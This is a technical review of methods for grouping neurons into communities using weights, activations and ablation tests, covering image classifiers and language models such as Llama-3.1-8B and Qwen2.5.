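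Training may also reduce the problem. Weight decay is a common training penalty on the sum of squared weights. The original neuron has a sum of 2² + 2² = 8, but the rescaled one has 20² + 0.2² = 400.04, so the penalty strongly favours the original. *PathProx* (2022) presents a general result called the Neural Balance Theorem: where the sum of squares is as small as possible for a given function, every ReLU neuron has equal incoming and outgoing norms. *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) gives a short proof. If the norms are $\|w\|$ and $\|v\|$, the best factor for the incoming weights is

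$$\alpha = \sqrt{\|v\| / \|w\|}$$

For the rescaled neuron, $\alpha = \sqrt{0.2/20} = 0.1$, which restores both weights to 2. An analyst can apply this formula to a trained network instead of waiting for weight decay to balance the weights. Balancing one neuron changes the norms of its neighbours, so the analyst has to repeat the calculation across the network several times.

Without weight decay, training does not remove an imbalance between a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (2018) proves that, for each neuron, training with infinitely small steps preserves the difference between the squared norms of these two sets of weights. If the weights start small, this difference stays small relative to the size they reach. Real training takes finite steps and usually stops before reaching an exact minimum, so the analyst should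 measure the balance.

### Edges and attributes from the same data

When the edges are correlations and the attributes are activation statistics, both are computed from the same table of activations, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. The joint model assumes that edges and attributes are independent given the communities, but a few unusual inputs can affect both.

Suppose an analyst records 1,000 inputs, 20 of which contain computer code. The activations of a set of neurons normally vary independently with a variance of 1, but they all rise by 10 on code. Those 20 inputs raise each neuron's mean by 0.2 and create a correlation of about 0.66 between every pair. Edges based on these correlations and attributes based on these means both reflect the same 20 inputs, so they aren't separate reasons to group the neurons, even though they seem to be.

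The model multiplies the two kinds of evidence. If the edges favour a community by 20 to 1 and the attribute favours it by 5 to 1, the combined odds are 100 to 1. But if the attribute only repeats what the edges already show, the odds should remain 20 to 1. The chance of a wrong assignment is then 4.8%, while the model calculates 1%.

More data would not fully solve the problem, because firing frequency limits how strongly two neurons can correlate. If each neuron is either on or off, one that fires on 10% of inputs can have a correlation of at most 0.33 with one that fires on 50%, while two that both fire on 10% can have a correlation of 1. Neurons that fire about equally often can therefore have stronger edges between them than neurons that don't, even if their functions are no more similar.

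*On the Evolution of Neuron Communities in a Deep Learning Architecture* (2021) reports that the neurons active most often and most strongly for a class of images tend to form a community in a graph based on joint activation. Part of this pattern is inevitable, because two neurons that are each active on 80% of the images in a class must be active together on at least 60% of them.

Correlations cause double counting even without attributes. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* uses 4,096 units and 1,000 samples, which give about 8.4 million correlations from only 4.1 million activations, so many of the correlations must be related. For example, if neuron A has a correlation of 0.9 with both B and C, then B and C must have a correlation of at least 0.62. An SBM treats these edges as independent once the communities are known, so it will tend to be overconfident.

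Computing the edges from half the inputs and the attributes from the other half prevents the same chance fluctuations from affecting both. However, how often neurons fire still limits how strongly they can correlate. Taking the edges from the weights further reduces the overlap between edges and attributes, but only after normalisation, because otherwise an arbitrary scale would affect both the weights and the activations. Some dependence remains because the network computes its activations from its weights.

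### Has anyone tried the joint model?

There appears to be no published fit of an attributed SBM to the weights and activations of a trained network.

Several papers combine parts of this approach for other purposes. *ActGraph* (2022) builds graphs with node features from a network's structure and activations to decide which test cases to examine first. *Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks* (2026) clusters neurons by their incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights to shrink the network. *FlowGenesis* (2026) draws diagrams of correlation-based clusters in which each node's size represents its mean absolute activation, but it does not use that activation for clustering. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) groups neurons and inputs together using only activations.

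Watanabe and colleagues came closest with a 2018 model, fitted with the EM algorithm, that works on one layer at a time. Each community has one probability of a positive link and another of a negative link to every individual neuron in the two neighbouring layers. This differs slightly from an SBM, which would define link probabilities between communities rather than between a community and each neuron. An earlier method, described in *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks* (2017), had already grouped neurons with similar connection patterns.

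They used activations only after they had found the communities. To measure how an input affects a community, they replaced that input with its average and recorded how much the community's activations changed. To measure the community's effect on each output, they ablated the community by replacing its activations with their averages.

Adding activations to the clustering would require only one more factor in the E-step, the Gaussian attribute term described earlier. However, with 256 neurons in each neighbouring layer, the weights would contribute 1,024 yes-or-no observations per neuron, compared with a handful of activation statistics. The weight observations are also not independent, because a weight that passes the positive threshold cannot pass the negative one. Watanabe and colleagues used sigmoid neurons, whose outputs always lie between 0 and 1, so the rescaling problem did not arise.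 For a ReLU network, an analyst would have to normalise the neurons before applying the threshold, since rescaling could otherwise move any nonzero weight above or below it.

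## Groups found from weights and groups found from activity in image classifiers

Work from 2021 and 2022 was the first to systematically compare weights and activations as sources of groups in trained networks. It grew out of earlier tests of whether a network's weights form groups at all. In image classifiers, the two sources did about equally well. With both, removing a group greatly reduced the network's accuracy more often than expected by chance, but few groups specialised in particular classes of image.

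### Dividing a network by its weights

Filan and colleagues scored each division of a network by the normalised cut mentioned earlier, or n-cut:

$$\text{n-cut}(X_1, \ldots, X_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

Here $W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)$ is the total strength of the edges that leave group $X_i$, and $\text{vol}(X_i)$ is the sum of its nodes' total edge strengths. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups $k$ makes it easier to interpret. If we pick a group at random, then pick one of the edge ends attached to its nodes with probability proportional to the edge's strength, the n-cut divided by $k$ is the probability that the edge leads out of the group.

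In the four-neuron network described earlier, the groups {x, 1, 2, P} and {y, 3, 4, Q} have an n-cut of 0 because no edge joins them. The groups {x, 1, 3, P} and {y, 2, 4, Q} have an n-cut of 1 because half of each group's edge strength leads to the other group.

Finding the division with the lowest n-cut would take far too long in a large network. Filan and colleagues approximated it with normalised spectral clustering, which starts from the matrix

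$$L_{\text{norm}} = I - D^{-1}A$$

where $A$ contains the edge strengths and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of each node's total edge strength. The algorithm computes the $k$ eigenvectors of this matrix with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector gives every node a number, and nodes joined by strong edges tend to get similar numbers. Every node therefore has $k$ coordinates, and k-means clustering groups the nodes whose coordinates are close together.

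### Comparing trained weights with shuffled ones

Some sets of weights are easy to divide into groups however they are arranged, such as when a few are large and the rest are tiny. To allow for this, Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and clustered every shuffled copy. If the arrangement of the weights did not matter, a trained network would have a lower n-cut than all 50 copies only about 2% of the time.

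They used 12 groups and three kinds of network: multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain layered networks without convolution, small convolutional networks (CNNs), and a deeper convolutional design called VGG. The MLPs and small CNNs learned to classify handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and the VGGs classified small photographs (CIFAR-10). Some networks had dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, or a penalty on the absolute size (L1) or the square (L2) of the weights. Filan and colleagues tested each network before and after pruning, which removed 90% of its weights. The table shows how many networks had a lower n-cut than all their shuffled copies:

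| Network | Training method | Before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | No regularisation | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| MLP | Dropout | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| MLP | L1 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| MLP | L2 | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Small CNN | No regularisation | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Small CNN | Dropout | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Small CNN | L1 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Small CNN | L2 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
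| VGG | No regularisation | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG | Dropout | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| VGG | L1 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG | L2 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG | Dropout and L2 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Dropout and pruning together made VGGs clusterable, but pruning made small CNNs trained with L2 less clusterable. Six large networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a much larger photo dataset, each had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of their 100 shuffled copies.

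The differences were often small. In MNIST MLPs without dropout or pruning, about 84% of a group's edge strength led out of the group, compared with 85% in the shuffled copies. Dropout and pruning widened the gap, with 70% leading out compared with 77% in the shuffled copies. For ResNet-50, one of the ImageNet networks, the figures were 34.4% and 34.9%. The shuffled copies varied so little that even this difference was statistically significant.

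A network can also have a low n-cut only because small groups of neurons are almost disconnected from the rest. This gave some networks trained with L2 n-cuts near zero, and Filan and colleagues retrained them until the problem went away. Shuffling also evens out the neurons' total edge strengths, so a trained network may differ from its shuffled copies only because some of its neurons have much stronger edges than others. A stricter control would keep each neuron's total edge strength the same.

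The result also depended on the number of groups. A separate test compared each of 40 pruned MLPs with 320 shuffled copies of itself. When the networks were divided into two groups, the number Murphy and colleagues used for the brain, none had a lower n-cut than all its copies. Thirty-seven did with four groups, and 39 did with ten.

### Clusterable weights without subtasks

Weights can become clusterable even when the task has no meaningful parts. Filan and colleagues trained MLPs on images of random pixels with random labels. With 60,000 images, the 20 networks could not learn the labels, and none was more clusterable than its shuffled copies. With 3,000 images, all ten networks trained without dropout memorised the labels and were more clusterable than every copy. Their average n-cut was 8.75 against 9.15 for the copies, a larger gap than for MNIST (8.88 against 9.18). Clusterability therefore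 accompanied learning, but the groups could hardly correspond to subtasks, because the images and labels were random.

Other experiments used tasks that do have separate parts. In one, the network received two digits side by side and had to give the last digit of their sum, so it could process each half separately before combining the results. In the control task, both digits were the same and the network only had to identify the digit. After pruning, the gap between trained and shuffled networks was 0.72 for the sum and 0.11 for the control. For pairs of clothing images, the gaps were 0.41 and 0.35, so the difference between the tasks was in the same direction but much smaller.

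Networks trained on both digits and pictures of vertical lines had n-cuts between those of networks trained on either alone. If different parts of a network handled different kinds of input, the networks trained on both should have been more clusterable than the others.

The starting weights also affected how easily the trained networks divided into groups. Before training some MLPs, Filan and colleagues gave each hidden neuron one of ten random tags, multiplied the weights between neurons with the same tag by 4.6, and multiplied the other weights by 0.6. After training and pruning on MNIST, these networks had an average n-cut of 5.75, compared with 8.88 for ordinary ones, but almost the same accuracy. Networks with similar accuracy can thus differ greatly in how easily their weights divide into groups.

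An earlier version of this work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), also tested MLPs on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs, where their accuracy was only about 42%. Without dropout, one of the ten networks was more clusterable than all its shuffled copies, and five were less clusterable than all of theirs. With dropout, nine of the ten were more clusterable than all their shuffled copies.

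### Testing the groups by ablation

Hod and colleagues asked whether such groups have specific functions, and whether groups found from activations do better. They divided each network in four ways, using either weights or squared correlations between activations, and clustering either the whole network at once or one layer at a time. They used 16 groups for smaller networks and 32 for ImageNet networks. They then compared each group's neurons in a given layer with 19 random groups of the same size from that layer.

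A group's importance is the drop in accuracy on test images when all the weights into and out of its neurons are set to zero. Zeroing can put a network into a state it never reaches in normal use. However, Han and colleagues found the same general pattern of damage in a language model whether they replaced neurons' activations with zero, their average values or their values on an altered input.

Coherence is the extent to which a group's neurons respond to the same thing. Hod and colleagues measured it in three ways:

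- **Class range:** the difference between the largest and smallest drop in accuracy across classes. It is high if removing the group harms some classes much more than others.
- **Visualisation score:** how strongly a single artificial image, designed for the purpose, can excite the whole group.
- **Output entropy:** how uncertain the network is about the class of that artificial image. Low entropy suggests that the group is associated with one class.

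They ranked each group against its 19 random counterparts and converted the rank into a percentile $p_i$, from 0.025 for a group that beat all 19 to 0.975 for one that lost to all 19. The Fisher statistic combines the $n$ groups in a network:

$$F = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i$$

Random groups would score 0.98 on average. The logarithm gives the best groups extra influence, so a network can score well even if many of its groups do badly. If half the groups did better than all their counterparts and half did worse than all of them, the statistic would be about 1.86.

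### Weights against activations

Each pair of numbers below gives the Fisher statistic for clustering the whole network, followed by the statistic for clustering one layer at a time:

| Network and data | Importance, weights | Importance, activations | Visualisation, weights | Visualisation, activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 2.13, 2.05 | 1.46, 1.69 | 1.32, 1.21 | 1.34, 1.36 |
| Small CNN, MNIST | 1.29, 1.10 | 1.73, 1.46 | 1.10, 1.02 | 1.09, 1.05 |
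| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50, 1.15 | 1.40, 1.56 | 1.46, 1.00 | 2.34, 2.67 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54, 2.15 | 1.89, 1.66 | 1.72, 1.90 | 1.82, 1.85 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | – | – | 1.91, 2.23 | 1.87, 2.01 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42, 1.29 | 1.30, 1.31 | – | – |

For importance, 19 of the 20 results were significantly better than chance. Weights had the higher statistic in six of the ten direct comparisons and activations in four. For the visualisation score, the counts were reversed. Hod and colleagues concluded that neither source was clearly better, although they had expected weights to do worse because weights contain no information about the network's inputs.

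Activation-based clustering had its largest advantage over weight-based clustering in the visualisation scores of the CIFAR-10 networks, but that measure favours it. The score adds up the size of the neurons' pre-ReLU activations, and the activation-based method groups neurons whose pre-ReLU activations rise and fall together, so one image can excite many of them at once. Importance is a fairer basis for comparison because it depends on accuracy, which neither clustering method uses.

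The groups rarely matched the classes. In VGG-16, the Fisher statistics for class range were between 0.49 and 0.70, well below chance, so removing a group spread the damage more evenly over the classes than removing random neurons did. The CIFAR-10 networks were an exception, with weight-based groups that scored 2.12 and 1.27, though their activation-based groups were close to chance. Output entropy was at best slightly better than chance for both weight-based and activation-based groups.

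Classes may be the wrong tasks to test, because a group that detects fur, for example, would help with many kinds of animal. To illustrate coherence, Hod and colleagues trained MLPs to add two digits shown side by side and plotted the pixels that correlated with each group in the first layer. With all four clustering methods, most groups responded mainly to one half of the image. A test based on the ten possible answers could easily miss this specialization.

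### How important was a typical group?

Hod and colleagues also calculated an effect measure, the average of $2x/(x+\mu)$ over all groups, where $x$ is a group's score and $\mu$ is the average score of its random counterparts. A group that scores the same as this average gets a value of 1. For importance, 13 of the 20 effect measures were below 1, and five were clearly above it. The researchers concluded that their methods found some unusually important groups, but that the typical group was often no more important than a random one.

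The second part of this conclusion is less certain than it looks, because the effect measure is biased downwards when scores vary widely. Suppose removing a random group does no damage half the time and twice the average damage the rest of the time. Random groups would get values of 0 and 1.33, which average 0.67. An effect measure below 1 therefore does not show that the groups were less important than random ones.

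The random controls may also be too easy to beat. Some neurons matter more than others, so a method that gathers the important ones will find important groups even if their members do not work together. *Spectral structural distortion reveals redundant neurons in neural networks* (2026) supports this concern. In a small convolutional network trained on MNIST, a neuron's score in a graph based on activity predicted how much damage removing it would do. For weights, *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) compares the neurons with the largest weights to those that reduce accuracy the most when removed individually. A better control for a group would be a random set of neurons that are individually as important as the group's members.

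### What neurons receive and what they affect

The choice is not only between weights and activations. *Clustering units in neural networks* distinguishes upstream similarity, which depends on how neurons respond to inputs, from downstream similarity, which depends on how they affect the output. It uses two measures of each:

| Measure | Direction | Two neurons are similar if |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance | Upstream | Their activations vary together across images |
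| Input sensitivity | Upstream | Changes to the same pixels affect both |
| Output sensitivity | Downstream | Changing either one affects the same outputs |
| Loss Hessian | Downstream | The effect of changing one on the network's error depends on the other |

Each measure has a raw and a normalised version, which makes eight in all. The experiment covered 249 MLPs trained on MNIST, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and clustered every layer with all eight measures. The clustering algorithm looked for the division with the highest modularity score:

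$$Q = \sum_c \left(e_c - a_c^2\right)$$

For each group $c$, $e_c$ is the share of all similarity that lies between the group's own members, and $a_c$ is the group's share of all similarity, counting both similarity within the group and similarity to other groups. The squared term, $a_c^2$, is the share expected within the group by chance. Two equal groups with no similarity between them would have $Q = 0.5$.

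Groups from different upstream measures mostly agreed with each other, as did groups from different downstream measures, but upstream and downstream groups agreed little. The paper shows the amount of agreement only as shades in a heat map. A similar split appeared in 500 untrained networks, so training did not cause it, and training reduced it only slightly.

In the four-neuron network, for example, when x and y are always equal, covariance groups neuron 1 with neuron 3, but output sensitivity groups neuron 1 with neuron 2, because both affect P and neither affects Q.

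All eight measures use activations or gradients, so this is not direct evidence that weights and activations disagree, but it does suggest a complication for groups based on weights. A neuron's incoming weights help determine what it responds to, and its outgoing weights help determine what it affects. The graphs of Filan and colleagues treat both as the same kind of edge, so their groups may be a compromise between grouping neurons by what they respond to and grouping them by what they affect.

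### Dropout and duplicate neurons

The same experiment varied the type and strength of regularisation. Dropout increased $Q$ more than any other method, although the researchers had expected it to reduce modularity by spreading each function over many neurons. L2 also increased $Q$, while L1 had a surprisingly weak effect. Dropout hardly changed the number of groups but made neurons within a group more alike, apparently because near-copies protect a network when some of its neurons are switched off.

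This may explain why Filan and colleagues found that dropout makes weights more clusterable. It is also a possible, less interesting explanation for the results of Hod and colleagues, since near-copies would respond to the same images, and removing them all would do more damage than removing unrelated neurons. Hod and colleagues argue that duplication is not the whole explanation, because clustering by activations should find copies better than clustering by weights, yet its groups were not consistently more important. A more direct test would be to remove all but one member of a group and scale up the remaining neuron's activation. If the members were copies, the network should work almost as well as before.

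### Neurons with similar connections

The older method in *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks*, which groups neurons by their connection patterns, did well on a problem with a known answer. Three separate networks, each with 15 neurons per layer, generated the data, and one network with 45 neurons per layer learned to imitate all three. Clustering its weights recovered the three parts. The method still worked almost perfectly when the original networks had up to seven extra bundles of connections between their groups, but it began to merge groups with eight or more.

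The same paper tested whether networks with clearer communities make smaller errors on new data. They did under most settings on the artificial problem, with correlations between modularity and error of −0.24 to −0.61. The correlation was only −0.03 for a network trained on statistics about Japanese municipalities, so the relation may depend on the data having separate parts.

Watanabe and colleagues had more difficulty with a network that classified drawings of ten simple shapes. Several communities in the same layer used similar parts of the image or affected similar outputs, so it was hard to tell what each community did. The researchers suggested working out the role of each neuron first and then clustering neurons by role.

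*Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation* (Watanabe, 2018) described each neuron by its correlation with every input and every output. The method then merged similar neurons step by step into larger groups, which avoids having to choose the number of groups in advance. It treated two neurons as having the same role if all their correlations were equal in size but opposite in sign.

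Describing each neuron by its correlations with the network's inputs and outputs can give one side more influence than the other. For MNIST images of 14 by 14 pixels, each neuron had 196 correlations with inputs and only ten with outputs, so the inputs could easily dominate. The same problem may have affected a network that predicted the prices of three vegetables from the previous 36 months. Its three main groups used different inputs but had similar correlations with the outputs. Giving the inputs and outputs equal total weight would show whether the groups depend on this imbalance.

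### The missing joint test

None of these studies clustered weights and activations together, although *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks* had suggested in 2017 that using each neuron's output might make community detection more precise.

The scores Hod and colleagues reported cannot show whether a joint method would help, because two divisions can score equally well without sharing a single group. Measuring the overlap between the existing groups would be an easy first step.

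A direct test could add joint clustering as a fifth method, using the same number of groups per layer as the other four. It should also include tasks other than recognising a class, such as processing one half of an image.

*Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) suggests another way to combine structure and function. It scores each weight by setting it to zero and measuring how much the network's output changes on each task. A faster approximation multiplies the squared weight by the average squared gradient of the output with respect to that weight. The rescaling of ReLU neurons described earlier changes neither score, so these scores could provide edges without an arbitrary scale. Anyone who clustered neurons with them would need to test the groups on different tasks, because the edges would already contain the results of ablation on the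 original tasks.

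## Neuron communities in language models

In the image classifiers described earlier, groups of neurons were often important but rarely specialised. Studies of language models have produced clearer results, mainly by grouping neurons that influence the same predictions. Shilov and colleagues found thousands of small communities in Llama-3.1-8B and tested them by ablation. They also compared several ways of scoring neurons, and this comparison is the closest evidence so far on whether combining activity and connectivity works better than using either alone. Another study grouped neurons by activation alone, and a third grouped whole weight matrices by the skills they seemed to serve, but neither tested its groups by ablation.

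### Choosing the neurons

Shilov and colleagues used ten million prompts. Half came from educational web pages, a quarter from Wikipedia and a quarter from mathematical texts, and the researchers added about 500,000 more on topics such as computer code and the grammar of other languages. For each prompt, they considered only the last position, where the model predicts the next word. For neuron $j$, the score described earlier is

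$$a_j = \left| h_j \, \frac{\partial \log p(\hat{y})}{\partial h_j} \right|$$

where $h_j$ is the neuron's activation and $\hat{y}$ is the word the model considers most likely. If a neuron has an activation of 2 and each extra unit of activation raises the log probability by 0.3, its score is 0.6. This estimates how much the log probability would change if the neuron's activation were zero, assuming that the effect is proportional to the activation.

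The researchers checked the scores against 28 neurons in layer 18 that Feucht and colleagues had already linked to addition. The 40 neurons in that layer with the highest average scores on addition problems included 17 of the 28. For problems about weekdays, the top 40 included 14 of the 15 known neurons. Forty random neurons from the layer's 14,336 would usually include none of the known neurons.

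Two neurons shared an edge if they were both among the top five in their layers on at least five of the same prompts, and if this happened at least eight standard deviations more often than chance would predict. The researchers left out the last two layers, where influence seemed to be spread over more neurons. After clustering, they also removed 17 "always on" neurons, which were in the top five on more than 20% of prompts.

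### Leiden clustering

The clustering step looks for the division with the highest score under the Constant Potts Model:

$$\sum_c \left[ e_c - \gamma \binom{n_c}{2} \right]$$

Here $e_c$ is the total strength of the edges inside community $c$, and $n_c$ is its number of nodes. A community's score is the total strength of its edges minus $\gamma$ for every pair of members. Suppose the edges between three neurons have strengths 300, 300 and 100. At $\gamma = 128$, grouping all three scores 700 − 384 = 316, while grouping only one pair joined by an edge of 300 scores 172. At $\gamma = 256$, all three score −68 and the pair scores 44, so leaving out the third neuron is better.

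Edge strength in this graph is measured in standard deviations above chance, and $\gamma$ has the same unit. If two neurons are each in the top five on 1% of ten million prompts, a strength of 32 means they share about 2,000 prompts, and a strength of 1,024 means they share about 33,000, a third of the prompts on which each neuron appears. Shilov and colleagues clustered the graph six times, doubling $\gamma$ from 32 to 1,024, and kept communities of up to 128 neurons.

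The more common modularity score can hide small communities inside large ones, which is a serious drawback when looking for six neurons among hundreds of thousands. The Constant Potts Model avoids this problem, but an algorithm still has to find a good division. The Louvain algorithm moves one node at a time to the community that raises the score most, then merges each community into a single node and repeats. Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, showed that this can produce communities with disconnected parts. If a node that connects two halves of a community moves elsewhere, the halves may stay in the same community even though no edge joins them. After the merge, the algorithm can no longer separate them. In their experiments, up to 25% of Louvain's communities were badly connected and up to 16% were disconnected.

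Traag and colleagues' Leiden algorithm adds a step before the merge. Within each community, it starts again from single nodes and joins only those that are well connected. The resulting pieces become the nodes of the next round, so the algorithm can still move them into different communities. Traag and colleagues proved that every community the algorithm returns is connected.

### Testing communities by ablation

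Shilov and colleagues tested the communities on another ten million prompts. In each test, they set some neurons to zero in chosen layers and measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical.

| Test | Neurons set to zero in the chosen layers | KL divergence needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Community necessity | The community | At least 0.7 |
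| Layer necessity | All except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All except the community and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |

If the model was almost certain of the next word, a divergence of 0.7 means the word's probability has fallen to about 50%, and 0.2 means it has fallen to about 82%. Layer necessity matters because any group would seem sufficient in layers that have little effect on the prediction. The test sets only MLP neurons in the chosen layers to zero and leaves the rest of the model working, so a community that passes accounts for what those layers contribute.

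A community can pass the test with all its layers or only some of them. The researchers tried every unbroken stretch of each community's list of layers, which gives a community spread over ten layers 55 chances to pass on each prompt. With thousands of communities, some will pass by luck, so the results should be compared with those of random groups.

### The community for "an"

To test how consistently the six neurons introduced earlier affect predictions after "an", Shilov and colleagues took 8,000 random prompts ending in that article:

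| Neurons set to zero in the six layers | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| The six community neurons | 4.99 |
| All except four always-on neurons | 3.15 |
| All except the community and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 |

The six layers contain 86,016 neurons, but these ten were enough to preserve most predictions. Removing only the six neurons did more damage than removing nearly all the neurons in those layers, possibly because other neurons there make words that do not fit after "an" more likely, and the six normally outweigh them.

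The community passed all three tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in "an". This suggests a specific function, but it does not show that removing the six neurons leaves other predictions intact. The researchers tested a community only on prompts where at least one of its neurons was in the top five, and a prompt where removing the neurons damaged the prediction would not count if the community failed the sufficiency test. Showing a double dissociation would require testing this community and a second one on both "an" prompts and another kind of prompt.

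### Redundancy within a community

The experiment mentioned earlier, in which Shilov and colleagues removed the six neurons in every combination, used 100 prompts and gave these results:

| Community neurons kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| The neurons in layers 14 and 5 | 0.07 |
| The neurons in layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| Only the neuron in layer 14 | 0.68 |
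| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 alone produces most of the group's effect, but the others can replace it. The researchers call this "redundant voting". Removing the neurons in layers 14 and 5 together raised the divergence to 0.65, and removing the one in layer 12 as well raised it to 2.20.

Redundancy can make a correct but incomplete community look useless. The pair whose ablation did the most damage averaged 0.65, just below the necessity threshold of 0.7. If a clustering algorithm had split the six neurons into three pairs, each pair would have missed the threshold on average, even though all six neurons contribute to the same function. A failed ablation test may mean that the group was too small. Comparing clustering methods at only one group size could favour whichever method happens to return complete groups at that size.

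Not all communities are this redundant. One group of seven neurons copies names from earlier in the text. Removing its neuron in layer 23 raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### How much the communities explain

Shilov and colleagues count a prompt as explained if a community passes all three tests in the same set of layers. The share of prompts explained depends on how many layers that set must include:

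| Requirement | Share of held-out prompts |
|---|---|
| At least one layer | 10.3% |
| At least four layers | 8.7% |
| At least twelve layers | 3.3% |
| At least one layer, using no more than 16 neurons | 6.7% |

These figures describe only parts of the model's computation. A prompt in the first row may have only one of 32 layers explained, and the communities may have nothing to do with how the model understood the rest of the text. Small groups of neurons may also explain more than these figures show, because the method may miss groups that matter on few prompts or whose members work at earlier positions in the text. When the model answers "2+5=", for example, some neurons may process the 2 and the 5 before the model reaches the equals sign.

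The researchers used GPT-5.6-terra to classify 5,281 communities found at $\gamma = 256$. It labelled 42.3% of them as completing common phrases, such as "each other", and 19.5% as suppressing particular words. Grammar communities made up only 2.9% of the total but 15.3% of the prompts that the classified communities explained. Retrieval and computation communities made up 3.7%. One of these, with 42 neurons, helps with multiplication. Without it, the studied model completes "799 = 17 x" with 43 instead of 47. The labels may be too broad or wrong, but they suggest that most of the communities have small, local functions.

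The results also depend on $\gamma$. The best single setting explained 5.7% of prompts, the best two together explained 8.1%, and all six explained 10.3%. Combining settings helped because they produced different communities. Adding eight more settings raised the total by less than 0.1 percentage points, so the overall coverage is fairly stable.

Each clustering also puts every neuron in exactly one community. If two behaviours have separate communities, a neuron that helps with both is left out of one, though a clustering with a different setting may include it in the other.

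### Grouping neurons and inputs by activation

In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) used only activations and looked for much larger groups. They studied three Qwen2.5 models with 8,400 inputs, split equally among coding, mathematics, linguistics, knowledge, translation, ethics and writing, using 7,000 to find the groups and 1,400 for testing. For each neuron and input, they averaged the size of the activation over the whole text, then standardised the averages so that every neuron had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Standardising removes the arbitrary scale that can distort raw activations.

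The method divides the neurons into $K$ groups and the inputs into $K$ matching groups. It maximises

$$\mathcal{L} = \xi \cdot B, \qquad B = \frac{K}{\sum_k \frac{1}{|U_k||S_k|}}$$

where $\xi$ is the average activation of neurons on the inputs in their own group, and $|U_k|$ and $|S_k|$ are the numbers of neurons and inputs in group $k$. The algorithm starts from a simple clustering. It moves each neuron to the group that gives the highest score, does the same for each input, and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

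The balance term $B$ prevents the method from returning one huge group and several tiny ones, but it penalizes uneven groups very heavily. With 100 neurons and 100 inputs, two equal groups give $B = 2{,}500$, while a split of 90 and 10 gives about 198. The uneven split would need an average activation almost 13 times as high to match the equal split's score. Real functions may well differ in size, and this objective makes such differences hard to find.

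Yu and colleagues compared their algorithm with standard methods. These are some of the results for the largest model with ten groups:

| Method | Average activation $\xi$ | Balance $B$ (millions) | Objective (millions) | Accuracy in predicting categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.639 | 20.6 | 13.1 | 70.7% |
| Mini-batch k-means | 0.624 | 20.1 | 12.5 | 73.4% |
| Spectral co-clustering | 0.522 | 32.3 | 16.9 | 64.9% |
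| Yu and colleagues | 0.702 | 35.9 | 25.2 | 75.4% |

The paper's method scored much higher than the others on the objective, but it was the only method designed to maximise that objective. Most of its advantage over k-means came from balance, which was 74% higher, while average activation was 10% higher. This model has about 530,000 neurons, so ten equal groups would have a balance of 37.1 million. The algorithm came close to that limit, so its groups must have been nearly equal in size.

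The last column reports a fairer test, in which Yu and colleagues averaged each group's activation on an input and trained a linear classifier to predict the input's category from those ten averages. Guessing would be right 14% of the time. Their method's groups gave the highest accuracy for all three models and every number of groups, though the lead over the best alternative ranged from 0.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Spectral co-clustering beat k-means on the objective but predicted the categories less well, so a high objective value does not guarantee informative groups.

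Accurate prediction is evidence that the groups respond selectively, but not that they perform separate computations. A language model summarized the inputs that most activated each of five groups, and the summaries included descriptions of short direct queries, texts in languages other than English, creative writing, and programming problems. Yu and colleagues don't report ablating these groups to test whether the studied model needs them to process such texts.

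### Weight matrices and human skills

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, asked whether parts of a language model match skills studied by psychologists. Their nodes, which they call modules, were whole weight matrices with millions of weights each. Each layer has seven, four for attention and three for the MLP. They studied Llama 2, its chat version and the related model Vicuna.

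They built the graph in several steps:

1. They gave ChatGPT 3.5 a list of 53 skills, such as working memory and empathy, and asked which ones each question required. The questions came from 174 multiple-choice datasets, with up to 100 from each.
2. For every dataset, they pruned the model by removing the weights that seemed least important for its questions. A matrix's importance was the share of its weights that survived, multiplied by one minus the change in accuracy. If 80% of the weights survived and accuracy changed by 10 percentage points, the importance was 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.
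3. They combined the two sets of results to estimate how important each matrix was for each skill.
4. They linked matrices that were important for the same skills, and linked skills that relied on the same matrices.

They then ran Louvain clustering on both graphs. The communities of skills hardly matched the four human categories of memory, executive function, language and social cognition. The adjusted Rand index stayed between about −0.05 and 0.08, where 0 is expected by chance. The communities of matrices, however, differed significantly in the skills associated with them.

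Bhandari and colleagues next tested whether these communities were useful for training. They fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on datasets that matched a community's skills, updating only that community's matrices. This changed the weights more than training a random set of matrices of the same size, but it did not make the model significantly more accurate. Training all the matrices gave the highest accuracy.

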